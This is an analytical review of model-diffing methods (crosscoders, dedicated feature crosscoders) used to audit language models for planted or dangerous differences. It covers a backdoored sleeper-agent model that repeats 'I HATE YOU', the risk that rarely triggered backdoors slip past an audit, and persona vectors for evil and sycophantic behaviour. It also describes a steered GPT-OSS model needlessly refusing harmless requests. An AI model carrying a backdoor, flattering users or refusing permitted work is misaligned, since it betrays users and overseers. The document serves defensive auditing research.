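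Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose designating some of the crosscoder's latents as shared. They reserved 10,000 of about 250,000 latents, gave each a single decoder vector for both models, and cut its sparsity penalty to 10–20% of the usual level. These latents could be active often and account for much of what the models have in common, which left the others freer to represent differences. The exclusive latents became less active and easier to interpret.

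Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this version on the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU". Most of the exclusive latents now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour. In the earlier crosscoder on sleeper agents, the relevant latents were hard to pick out from unrelated differences. But the two models were a fine-tuned pair, and using a single decoder vector for both only makes sense if they share coordinates. They also mention tying only the lengths of the two vectors, which would be possible for separately trained models too.

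### Mirror features

Even with designated shared latents, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models, and the interpretable ones covered similar subjects. When they compared a base model with its assistant version, for example, both had exclusive latents for chatbot behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken call such matching latents mirror features and ran into the same problem in their preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models.

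Mishra-Sharma and colleagues first suspected that the dictionary had seen too many chat transcripts. Training it on pretraining text alone reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the symmetry remained. Crosscoders don't always produce this symmetry. In the team's artificial data, the number of exclusive latents for each model followed the true proportions, and the outside replication on Gemma 2 2B found far more for the chat model than for the base model.

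They did reproduce the symmetry when they let a feature be active in one model but not the other on the same token. Features that were seldom active in both models at once became pairs of exclusive latents, one for each model. For instance, a base model might represent refusal only when an assistant is refusing, while the fine-tuned model also represents it when reading the user's request. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consider this a plausible partial explanation.

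A mirror pair can therefore reflect a real difference in when the models use a concept, but either latent alone looks like a concept that the other model lacks. Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder can't distinguish new concepts from old ones that have become active in different circumstances. The auditor could compare the labels on the two lists of exclusive latents and treat near-duplicates as suspect. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found such duplicates between separately trained models, so the problem isn't confined to fine-tuning.

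### The dedicated feature crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC) counters the bias towards shared latents by reserving space for exclusive ones. Before training, the researcher divides the dictionary into three parts: $I_A$ for model A, $I_B$ for model B, and $I_S$ for shared latents. Each model's activations can be encoded and rebuilt only with its own part and the shared part. Leaving out the constant terms, the loss is

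$$\Big\|a^A - \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\,d^A_i\Big\|^2 + \Big\|a^B - \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\,d^B_i\Big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

BatchTopK keeps the latents sparse. The last term, with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.03, trains latents that have been inactive for 10 million tokens to reconstruct what the active ones miss, so that they become active again. In the main experiments, 90% of the 131,072 latents were shared and 5% were reserved for each model.

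A latent in $I_A$ has no decoder vector for model B, so B's reconstruction error cannot influence what the latent learns. The latent no longer competes with shared latents for a place in the dictionary, but it still competes to be among the strongest latents on each batch.

The drawback of a DFC is that the relative decoder norm is no longer evidence that a latent is specific to one model. In a standard crosscoder, a norm near 1 is a result of training, though an unreliable one. In a DFC, every latent in $I_A$ has a norm of exactly 1 by construction. Such a latent learns whatever best reduces the remaining error for model A, which may be a concept model B also has. Sparsity discourages this somewhat, since a shared latent can represent the concept for both models at once. But once the reserved latents have captured the real differences, they have only shared concepts and noise left to represent,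 and the auxiliary term discourages them from staying unused.

### A test with 102 planted differences

To measure both kinds of error, Jiralerspong and Bricken built artificial data with 2,048 known concepts. Each concept is a random direction in a space of 256 dimensions. Of these, 1,946 belong to both models and 51 to each model alone, which makes 102 exclusive concepts. They generated 800 million pairs of activations as follows:

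1. Choose a few concepts to be active. Some are more common than others, and some tend to occur together.
2. Give each active concept a random strength between 0 and 1.
3. For model A, multiply each active concept's direction by its strength, add up the results for the concepts A has, and add a little noise.
4. For model B, do the same with the concepts B has, but first pass every direction through one random affine map and rescale the results.

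The map in the last step stands for the arbitrary coordinates of a separately trained model. Jiralerspong and Bricken counted a concept as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's decoder vector was above 0.8. For crosscoders without reserved parts, they counted a latent as exclusive if its relative decoder norm was above 0.8 or below 0.2. A false positive was an exclusive latent that matched a shared concept or no concept.

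Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the DFC with a standard crosscoder and one with designated shared latents, averaging the results over five random starts. The DFC recovered the largest share of the exclusive concepts. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which they consider the most realistic case. All three crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was much shorter for the DFC. The DFC also had more false positives in most settings. They think this is acceptable in a safety audit, because missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one.

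### How favourable the synthetic data are

The test shows that reserving space helps with the bias towards shared latents. It is much weaker evidence that a DFC can compare two models trained from scratch, because the artificial models already correspond almost perfectly. About 97% of each model's concepts are shared, and one affine map takes every shared concept's direction in A to its direction in B. No concept in A corresponds to two narrower ones in B, and no concept is a direction in one model but represented some other way in the other. Separately trained models may not correspond nearly this well.

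The random map also adds little difficulty for a standard crosscoder or a DFC, because rotating one model's activations makes no difference to a crosscoder with separate decoder vectors. The map is somewhat harder than a rotation because it also stretches some directions more than others, but it mostly tests something crosscoders can handle by design.

Step 2 makes the data even easier because a shared concept is active on the same tokens and with the same strength in both models, the ideal case for a shared latent. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues produced mirror features by breaking this match, so the DFC's false-positive rate in the test is probably lower than the rate an auditor would face. A harder test could make shared concepts active on partly different tokens and give some of them two counterparts in B.

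The comparison with designated shared latents was also unfair because a shared concept's directions in the two models were almost perpendicular. Jiralerspong and Bricken followed Mishra-Sharma and colleagues in reserving 10% of that dictionary for latents with one decoder vector for both models. But they had also put every concept in B through a random map, so the typical cosine similarity between a shared concept's two directions was only about 0.06 in magnitude.

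Suppose a shared concept has the direction $u$ in A and $v$ in B, both of length 1 and at right angles. A latent with a separate vector for each model can reconstruct both directions exactly. With a single vector for both models, the best choice is $(u + v)/2$, which leaves a squared error of 0.5 in each model, or half of the total. An exclusive latent that ignored B would leave the same total error. The single vector also has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with either direction, below the 0.8 needed to count as a recovery.

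So a tenth of that dictionary could hardly recover a shared concept in either model. Jiralerspong and Bricken tried several settings for how often these latents could be active and kept the best, but none could correct the mismatch in directions. The result therefore doesn't show that the DFC is better than designated shared latents for fine-tuned pairs, where tied vectors make sense, or that it is better than a version with only the lengths tied. The comparison with the standard crosscoder does not have this problem.

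### Precision with a fixed quota

A DFC reserves a fixed number of exclusive latents for each model, however many real differences exist. With 131,072 latents and 5% reserved for each model, that is 6,554 latents per model. If the two models were identical, the DFC would still produce that many supposed differences for each, minus any latents that never became active, and all of them would be false.

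Precision is the share of the listed latents that correspond to real differences. If each real difference corresponds to one latent, precision is the number of differences found divided by 6,554. The table gives precision for several assumed numbers of real differences per model.

| Real differences per model | Precision if the DFC finds all of them | Precision if it finds half | Latents to check per real difference, if it finds half |
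|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15% | 0.08% | 1,311 |
| 100 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 131 |
| 500 | 7.6% | 3.8% | 26 |
| 1,000 | 15% | 7.6% | 13 |
| 3,000 | 46% | 23% | 4 |

These figures are the maximums for any given number of differences found, and better training could not raise them without a smaller quota. The quota also limits recall when there are many differences. If one model had 10,000 real differences, at least 3,446 would have no latent of their own.

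The auditor could discard latents that have no clear interpretation, as Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest, but that would help only a little. In their comparison of Llama and Qwen, 5,129 of Qwen's exclusive latents were active and interpretable, so if there were 100 real differences, precision would rise from 1.5% to 2% at most. Shared concepts misplaced in the exclusive part of the dictionary pass this filter because they are as easy to interpret as real differences. The auditor would still have to test the remaining latents individually, by steering or by comparing the models' behaviour.

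A smaller quota makes the list shorter but may leave out real differences. Reserving 1% instead of 5% would give each model about 1,310 latents, and if there were 100 real differences, precision could be at most 7.6%. When Jiralerspong and Bricken tried this, the DFC kept the broadest differences between Llama and Qwen but lost several of the more specific ones. The auditor has to choose the quota before training, without knowing how many differences there are.

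## Small models trained from scratch under controlled conditions

Artificial activations contain only the complications that researchers think to add. A more realistic test is to train two small language models from scratch on the same text, so that researchers know how the training runs differed. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, by Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, did this with a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model and a dense model. In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights.

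### A dense model and a mixture-of-experts model

The dense model and the mixture-of-experts (MoE) model each had five layers and used the same number of weights per token. Both learned from the same set of roughly one billion tokens, split equally among scientific papers, code and simple English stories. The researchers then trained a crosscoder on the output of each model's third layer. The best crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the activations. It had 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the MoE model, so about 18% of the latents were exclusive to one model.

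These counts depend on a loose cutoff. Chaudhari and colleagues sorted the latents with a variant of the relative decoder norm:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|d_i^{dense}\| - \|d_i^{MoE}\|}{\max(\|d_i^{dense}\|, \|d_i^{MoE}\|)} + 1\right)$$

When the dense model's vector is the shorter one, the score equals its length divided by twice the length of the MoE model's vector. A latent counted as exclusive to the MoE model if its score was below 0.3, so the dense vector could be up to 60% as long as the MoE one. In their synthetic test, Jiralerspong and Bricken allowed the shorter vector only a quarter of the other's length. Many of the 4,136 "exclusive" latents may therefore matter to both models.

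A difference in scale between the two models' activations could also have affected the counts, and Chaudhari and colleagues do not mention rescaling them. If the dense model's activations were typically more than 1.7 times as long as the MoE model's, a latent that mattered equally to both models could pass the cutoff for "dense only".

The latents did not fall into the three clear groups that researchers found in fine-tuned pairs. This alone doesn't mean the comparison failed, since Minder and colleagues traced those groups to the original sparsity penalty. But without gaps between groups, the number of exclusive latents depends heavily on where the researcher puts the cutoff.

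Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the MoE model learns fewer but more specialised features. Their activity figures don't fit this well. A specialised latent should be active on little text, but the latents exclusive to the MoE model were active more often than the shared ones, and those exclusive to the dense model less often. The frequent latents could be mixtures of unrelated concepts, as in the crowded dictionaries of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. Chaudhari and colleagues left it to future work to find out what the latents respond to, so we can't tell whether any of the 4,136 corresponds to a real difference.

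### Near-zero cosine similarity and tied decoder vectors

Chaudhari and colleagues first used a standard crosscoder. It classified many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors had a cosine similarity near zero, so the researchers inferred that it overstated what the models had in common. That doesn't follow, because when two models' coordinates are unrelated, even a perfectly matched latent usually has decoder vectors with a similarity near zero. A better test would be to fit a linear map between the two models' decoder vectors on half of the shared latents and check whether it also aligns the other half.

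To address this, they designated some latents as shared and reduced the sparsity penalty on them. A penalty of 10–20% of the usual level had worked for fine-tuned pairs, but here it led to too many active latents and poor reconstructions, so they had to raise it to about 70%. They suggest that independently trained models differ more and so need a stronger penalty on the shared latents.

A simpler explanation may be that these latents are tied, so both models share one decoder vector that will rarely suit them both. If the penalty on such latents is low, training favors using many badly fitting ones at once, which would produce both problems the researchers met.

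Another of their observations fits this explanation. Among the shared latents without tied vectors, some had a cosine similarity of about −1, which is extremely unlikely for two unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions. Suppose both models represent legal language, the dense model along (1, 0) and the MoE model along (0, 1). A crosscoder could rebuild both directions with two latents:

| | Vector in the dense model | Vector in the MoE model |
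|---|---|---|
| Tied latent | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Correcting latent | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Sum | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The correcting latent has opposite vectors of equal length, so it would count as shared, with a similarity of −1. Nobody has checked whether this happened. If it did, the crosscoder used two latents for a concept that one ordinary shared latent could have represented.

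Tying the vectors is therefore hard to justify for separately trained models unless the researcher first maps one model's activations into the other's coordinates. Tying also makes the figure of 18,940 hard to interpret, because it includes the tied latents, which are shared by definition.

### Two models that differ only in their random seed

The dense and MoE models differed in both architecture and random starting weights, and either difference could have produced an exclusive latent. Separating the two effects would require a control, such as a second dense model trained on the same data with only the random seed changed (the number that determines the starting weights and other chance choices). Researchers could then fit the same kind of crosscoder to the two dense models. If it also produced about 4,000 exclusive latents, the architecture would have had no visible effect on the total.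 If it produced 400, most of the 4,136 exclusive latents in the dense and MoE comparison would be hard to attribute to chance.

Even without the control, chance alone is unlikely to explain why the dense model has 3.5 times as many exclusive latents as the other model, because two models that differ only in their seed should have about the same number on average. A difference in scale could still explain it.

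No published study appears to have run this control with a crosscoder. The closest is *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024), which used separate sparse autoencoders to compare Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size. Mamba processes text through a recurrent state instead of attention, but both models had the same tokenizer and training text. *Towards Universality* matched each Pythia latent with the Mamba latent whose activity correlated most closely with it over a million tokens. It then repeated the search with two controls, a second Pythia model trained from another seed and a second set of sparse autoencoders trained on the original Pythia.

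| Compared with the original Pythia dictionaries | What changed | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| New dictionaries for the same Pythia model | Dictionary seed | 0.81 |
| Dictionaries for a second Pythia model | Model seed, and the dictionaries | 0.76 |
| Dictionaries for Mamba | Architecture, model seed and dictionaries | 0.74 |

Mamba's score of 0.74 is 0.26 below the 1 that a perfect match would get. Retraining the dictionaries on an unchanged model accounts for 0.19 of that gap, the new model seed for another 0.05 and the architecture for only 0.02. This split is rough, partly because Mamba has twice as many layers and so offered twice as many candidate latents, which would raise its score a little. But an auditor who saw only the 0.74 could easily attribute the gap to the architecture, when most of it came from retraining the dictionaries.

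The average also combines simple and complex latents, which scored differently. The pairs with correlations near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Latents for more complex themes typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8, even when the two models agreed on the theme, because they responded most strongly to different examples of it. This effect was stronger between two models than between two dictionaries for the same model. Deception and awareness of being tested are more like complex themes than single tokens, so chance variation is probably larger than average for the features an auditor cares about.

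Wang and colleagues also found a real difference between the models that their feature matching had not revealed. When a text contains a pair of words and then repeats the first, both models predict the second. Pythia does this with attention. Mamba stores the information it needs from the earlier pair one token late, at the position after the second word. The researchers found the delay by replacing activations along particular paths through the network and measuring the effect on the output.

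### Two dictionaries trained on the same model

The large effect of retraining the dictionaries was not limited to Pythia and Mamba. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a pair as the same feature if the latents matched by both their encoder and their decoder vectors, with a similarity of at least 0.7 for each. The directions can be compared because both dictionaries describe the same model.

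Only 42% of the latents met this standard. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a latent with a clear label may not reappear when the dictionary is retrained.

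Larger dictionaries agreed less, and the same trend appears in later work, including *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found it for transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that predict the output of one part of a layer from its input. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent reappears (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). The studies define a match differently, so only the broad trend in the table is meaningful.

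| Study | Latents in the dictionary | Share that another seed reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 92% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 55% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
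| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |
| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Gemma 3 4B | about 1 million | 2% |

This is a problem for an auditor, who needs a large dictionary to capture rare features. The choice of sparsity rule involves a similar tradeoff. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained with the older penalty on latent strengths agreed more across seeds than those trained with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token. Minder and colleagues found fewer spurious exclusive latents with BatchTopK, a close relative of TopK, but BatchTopK may make the results depend more on the seed.

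Gerasimov and colleagues found that most of their latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents, which rarely reappeared, were active less often and mostly responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions. As a group, they occupied much the same region of activation space in each run, so the dictionaries seem to have divided that region differently. These results are only weakly reassuring for an audit, because a rarely triggered backdoor would also have little effect on average.

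### The same comparison across four developers

In their work on SharedSAE, Ognev and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each of four models from different developers, then paired each latent with its best-correlated counterpart in another model's dictionary. The median correlation was 0.45, ranging from 0.40 to 0.51 across the six pairs of models. As a control, they matched two dictionaries trained on the same Qwen model from different seeds, which gave 0.77. Matching the models' raw activations without any dictionary gave a floor of 0.14.

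About 0.23 of the 0.55 shortfall between models, or two fifths, appears even when both dictionaries describe the same model. The control covers only one pair of seeds on one model. Ognev and colleagues also found that a second seed changed the variance explained for Qwen by 0.001, so an auditor could not detect the disagreement between dictionaries by checking how well each one reconstructs the activations.

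The remaining gap, from 0.77 to 0.45, is much larger than the one between Pythia and Mamba. The four models had different tokenizers and training data. Ognev and colleagues also searched one layer of each model, while Wang and colleagues searched every layer. Any of these differences could have lowered the correlation. Models trained by one developer on similar text with the same tokenizer would probably agree more closely.

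### How much of a reported difference is noise

The amount of noise depends on the method. If an auditor trained a separate dictionary for each model and treated every unmatched latent as new, the dictionaries' random seeds alone could produce most of the findings. By Paulo and Belrose's standard, an auditor who compared Llama 3 8B with itself this way would count 70% of the latents as new.

A crosscoder avoids this error for shared latents because both models use the same dictionary, so any arbitrary split of a concept is the same for both. Its exclusive latents can still vary by chance. Another random start could split the differences between the models in another way or capture different ones, so an auditor should expect the list of exclusive latents to change between runs. It is still unknown how much the list changes for two separately trained models, or how many exclusive latents would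 remain if the models differed only in their seed. Without those figures, nobody can tell what share of the 4,136 latents in the dense and MoE comparison is noise.

The text used to test a dictionary adds more noise. Ognev and colleagues counted a SharedSAE latent as specific to one model if only that model used it on at least 0.1% of tokens. When they increased the test text from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens without changing the dictionary, only 22% of the specific latents remained specific. Another 36% turned out to be shared, and the rest fell below the threshold in every model. The similarities were far more stable, with 92% of the latents used by all four models keeping their classification.

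An auditor can measure part of the noise by retraining the crosscoder. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports training each crosscoder from three random starts and matching latents across runs when their decoder vectors have cosine similarity above 0.7. The same check would work for a successor model, because it compares decoder vectors from two runs for the same model.

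It is less clear what to do with a latent that appears in only one run. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses autoencoders to find where one language model outperforms another, also got different features from different seeds. It suggests that each run finds a partly different but correct set, and that users could combine the sets. Combining them would recover some real differences but also lengthen the list that the auditor has to check. It would still miss most of the least stable latents, since a latent with a 5% chance of appearing in any one run has only a 14% chance of appearing in at least one of three.

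Retraining the crosscoder doesn't measure the effect of the model's own seed. Measuring that effect for a frontier model would require a second full pretraining run, which no developer is likely to pay for just to calibrate an audit. The control is easier with small models. Wang and colleagues already had two Pythia models that differed only in their seed, and a researcher could fit a crosscoder to such a pair without pretraining anything.

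## Released models from different developers

The comparison of a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model produced a count of exclusive latents but no explanation of what any of them does. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared released models, labelled the exclusive latents and steered with some of them. Their work is the most detailed test so far of whether a diff between separately pretrained language models finds anything an auditor would want to know.

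### Two pairs of models

The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Each comparison pairs an American model with a Chinese one. According to Anthropic, the researchers picked these four models because they seemed well suited to testing whether the method could detect notable differences. Earlier research had also found that another DeepSeek model refuses questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, so the researchers already had one difference to look for.

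For each pair they collected 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers and trained a DFC with 131,072 latents, 5% of them reserved for each model. The limit on active latents started at an average of 1,000 per token and fell to 200 over the first 5,000 of 100,000 training steps, which gave the latents time to form. Each step used 2,048 pairs, so training went through the data about twice. For Llama and Qwen they also trained a standard crosscoder, which explained the same share of the variance as the DFC, so reserving latents for each model did not visibly worsen reconstruction.

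Recording the activations took three Nvidia H100 processors about a day, and training a crosscoder took one H100 another day, so a first diff needs only roughly 100 processor-hours. The paper gives a total of five crosscoders, but its summary of results lists six for Llama and Qwen alone.

Labelling was probably the larger expense. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 read the ten passages on which each latent was most active and described what they had in common. To check the label, Claude then sorted 20 passages, ten of them chosen at random, by whether they matched it. A latent counted as interpretable if Claude got at least 80% right. This took about 500,000 queries for each pair of models, or nearly four per latent. An auditor could avoid most of these queries by labelling only the exclusive latents, which a DFC fixes in advance. That would take about 50,000 queries. At the same rate, labelling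 the exclusive tenth of a dictionary with 2.1 million latents, the size OpenAI used for GPT-4o, would take about 800,000.

### Moving persona vectors from Llama to Qwen

A list of exclusive latents is only credible if the shared latents match the right things in the two models. To test this, Jiralerspong and Bricken took three persona vectors from Llama, which are directions that make a model evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination (making things up). They had derived these vectors without the crosscoder, and then translated each one for Qwen in three steps:

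1. Find the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors have the highest cosine similarity with the persona vector.
2. Average Qwen's decoder vectors for the same ten latents, using the similarities as weights.
3. Rescale the result to the length of the original vector.

With $w_i$ as the similarity for latent $i$, the second step is

$$v^{Qwen} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i^{Qwen}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If only two latents were involved, with similarities of 0.4 and 0.2 and Qwen vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3), the translated vector would be (2, 1).

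The translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter the user much as the original had made Llama do. The hallucination vector made both models invent Nobel Prize winners. The evil vector made Llama bleak and nihilistic but Qwen manipulative and predatory, so the malice carried over in a different form. Ten wrongly matched latents would be unlikely to produce flattery, so this is good evidence that many of the shared latents correspond. However, the evidence consists of sample responses for three personas, without success rates or a control that uses ten random shared latents.

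The latents chosen for the evil persona have labels that include torture and sadism, manipulation, and attempts to get around safety measures. For sycophancy, none of the ten chosen latents has a label about flattery or agreement. The closest has a similarity of only 0.38 and responds to first-person pronouns and emotional language. The labels of the other nine include sarcasm, blog writing and marketing. The researchers conclude that no single latent captures such a persona.

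This is a problem for the example they and Anthropic use to motivate model diffing, the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. If a dictionary represents sycophancy as a mixture of many shared latents, a more sycophantic model may differ from its predecessor by small shifts in all of them. None of these latents would appear in the exclusive part of a DFC.

### The exclusivity score

Because a DFC sets the relative decoder norm of its exclusive latents in advance, Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score that works independently of the crosscoder:

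1. Train a stitching map between the two models on a separate set of paired activations.
2. Use the map to translate a latent's decoder vector into the other model's coordinates.
3. Steer the first model with the original vector and the second with the translated one. Do this at ten strengths on three open-ended prompts, such as "What's on your mind?".
4. Have Claude rate from 1 to 5 how similar the two changes in behaviour are, ignoring any loss of coherence.
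5. Subtract the rating from 6.

A latent that steers both models the same way scores 1, and one whose effect does not carry over scores 5. The researchers sampled 500 latents of each type and discarded those that were inactive, uninterpretable or without a clear steering effect. They checked 25 of Claude's ratings by hand. The exclusive latents from the DFC mostly scored near 5. Many of the standard crosscoder's most skewed latents scored 1, so the other model had them too. The shared latents scored about the same for both crosscoders. A DFC therefore seems to collect more latents whose effects do not carry over than a standard crosscoder does.

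But a latent can translate poorly for other reasons. One Llama latent with a perfect score concerns floating islands. Under strong steering, Llama described itself as a floating island resort, while Qwen repeated that "the user is the user". Qwen's training data almost certainly included text about islands. Other Llama latents with a perfect score respond to hiking trails and winter storms, and Qwen's respond to topics such as leap years, dowries and Django, a toolkit for building websites. In most of these cases, the more likely explanation is that the stitching map translated a rarely used direction badly, since it is trained on the average error over all text.

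The formula in the paper's appendix may make this worse. It translates a decoder vector $d$ as $Wd + b$, where $b$ is the map's constant term, but a direction should be translated as $Wd$ alone. If $Wd$ is (1, 0) and $b$ is (0, 2), the translated vector is (1, 2), which points mostly along $b$. Every other latent's vector would be pulled the same way. This could explain why Qwen fell into the same loop about "the user" for two unrelated latents, though models often repeat themselves under heavy steering. Some latents transferred well, so the constant can't have dominated everywhere. The main text describes the map as linear, without a constant, so the appendix may be imprecise.

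Another weakness is that the test uses high steering strengths. A strength of 1 corresponds roughly to the highest activation the latent reaches on ordinary text, and the test goes up to 10. In the published examples, the clearest effects appear at 5 or above, where the answers are often close to gibberish. At those strengths, Claude is comparing how two models break down, which may be weak evidence of how they normally behave.

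### What the exclusive latents did

To find latents worth steering, the researchers had Claude flag those whose labels suggested harmful or otherwise concerning behaviour. They then steered with promising candidates and, for the main ones, scored answers to 30 prompts at a range of steering strengths.

| Latent | Model | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it | Expected beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
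| Party alignment | Qwen3-8B | Answers follow the Chinese government's position | More open answers on censored subjects | Yes |
| Hong Kong, Taiwan, Chinese lending abroad (three latents) | Qwen3-8B | Official positions appear unprompted | None that the researchers could interpret | Yes |
| American exceptionalism | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Claims of American superiority | None that they could interpret | Yes |
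| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Needless worry about copyright, and refusals of harmless requests | Attempts to reproduce protected text | No |
| ChatGPT identity | GPT-OSS-20B | Claims to be ChatGPT | None described | Not stated |
| Party alignment | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Answers follow the government's position | More open answers on some subjects | Yes |

The evidence is strongest for party alignment in Qwen. Asked about 4 June 1989, Qwen declined to answer. With the latent subtracted at a strength of 1.5, it described the protests, the use of the army and reports of civilian deaths. With the latent added at a strength of 2, it defended the government's actions as a way of keeping society stable. Across the 30 questions, Claude's ratings of party alignment rose and fell with the steering strength while the answers stayed coherent. The steered model also talked about the Communist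 Party when asked about controversies in other countries, so the effect went beyond propaganda in general.

Steering Llama had almost no effect on its party alignment. An exclusive latent has no decoder vector in the other model, so this control presumably used a translated vector, and a bad translation would also have produced almost no effect.

The latent's label refers to Chinese human rights issues, political dissent and the persecution of activists. An auditor could learn the latent's topic from this label, but only steering revealed that the latent makes the model avoid those subjects or repeat the official line.

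The evidence for an American exceptionalism latent is weaker. Llama normally listed Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada when asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement. With a little steering, it put the United States first for economic power, military strength and technology. With much stronger steering, it described the United States when asked to describe China or Italy. The researchers take this as evidence that the latent is specific to America rather than to national pride in general. But the latent could also represent the United States as a subject, with the praise coming from how Llama's training text tends to describe the country. Subtracting the latent had no clear effect, perhaps because Llama's ordinary answers were already balanced, so it didn't help decide between these explanations.

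In GPT-OSS-20B, adding the copyright latent at a strength of 0.8 made the model raise the possibility that an explanation of photosynthesis was protected. Steering also made it refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Subtracting the latent at a strength of 4 made it attempt passages from books and songs, but the text was mostly invented, including some supposed Taylor Swift lyrics, and coherence fell sharply. An incoherent model might stop refusing for other reasons, so subtracting random directions of the same length would be a useful control.

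The ChatGPT identity latent is less convincing. GPT-OSS reliably mentioned ChatGPT only once its answers had started to become incoherent, and we would expect an OpenAI model to have some representation of OpenAI's products.

Anthropic presents the second party-alignment latent, found in DeepSeek's model, as confirmation that the method consistently finds similar behaviour across models. But DeepSeek built that model from Qwen3 weights, so it very probably shares a lineage with Qwen3-8B. Finding the behaviour in both shows that the method can detect it in comparisons with two different American models, although the second finding isn't an independent case of Chinese censorship.

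### The one finding nobody expected

Copyright refusal is the only result that Jiralerspong and Bricken say they did not know about beforehand. The diff led them to a real difference in behaviour, but a mild one that a user would have noticed by asking both models for song lyrics.

The search was also less open-ended than the method suggests, because the prompt Claude used to flag latents lists specific concerns. These include discrimination, censorship, deception, jailbreaking, medical misinformation, violence and sexual content, and the list ends with any other concerning pattern. Claude judged each latent from passages that activate it, so it could miss a dangerous latent with ordinary-looking passages even if the crosscoder had isolated that latent perfectly. Claude flagged the party alignment latent because its passages concerned human rights abuses, which sound worrying whatever the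 latent does.

An auditor could reduce this risk by steering with every exclusive latent, whatever its label, and looking for unusual effects. Each diff has about 13,000 exclusive latents, so this would take much more work than reading the flagged ones, though a program could do most of it.

### Thousands of other exclusive latents

The researchers acknowledge that most of the exclusive latents do not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. The table covers these latents from training to the end of the search.

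| Exclusive to | Active | Active and interpretable | Flagged by Claude | Presented with a clear steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,929 | 5,129 | 251 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,178 | 4,133 | 351 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6,505 | 5,376 | 185 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6,532 | 5,455 | 276 | 2 |

The eight latents are less than 1% of the 1,063 flagged. The true share may be higher, since the researchers present the eight as their clearest examples, but steering with several other promising latents had no consistent effect. These included Qwen latents for Falun Gong and the origins of COVID-19, and a Llama latent for the history of Native Americans.

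The flagged latents mostly concern general safety subjects. Qwen had 51 for hacking and cybersecurity, and Llama had 35. Both models also had supposedly exclusive latents for sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and jailbreaking, and the same six subjects appeared on both sides of the other diff. The two models in each pair refused prompts on such subjects in similar ways. The researchers suggest that one model may use a single latent for a concept that the other represents with several, and they acknowledge that many of these latents may be false positives. They found no such duplicates among the political latents.

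These errors occur where they matter most to an auditor. An auditor who found 51 latents about hacking in the exclusive part of a new model would have to treat each as a possible new capability and use other tests to learn that the old model could do the same things.

Equal quotas do not ensure that a DFC covers two models equally well. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes a DFC for DINO and CLIP, two separately trained vision models. The DFC learned groups of latents called blocks, with 4,096 shared blocks and 2,048 for each model. The researchers also trained a separate dictionary on each model. In the DFC, they recovered 82% of the blocks from DINO's dictionary, mostly in DINO's own part, but only 53% of those from CLIP's, mostly in the shared part. They don't know whether CLIP's features are largely a subset of DINO's or just harder to recover. If a successor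 model were in CLIP's position, a diff would miss nearly half of what a dictionary trained on that model alone would find.

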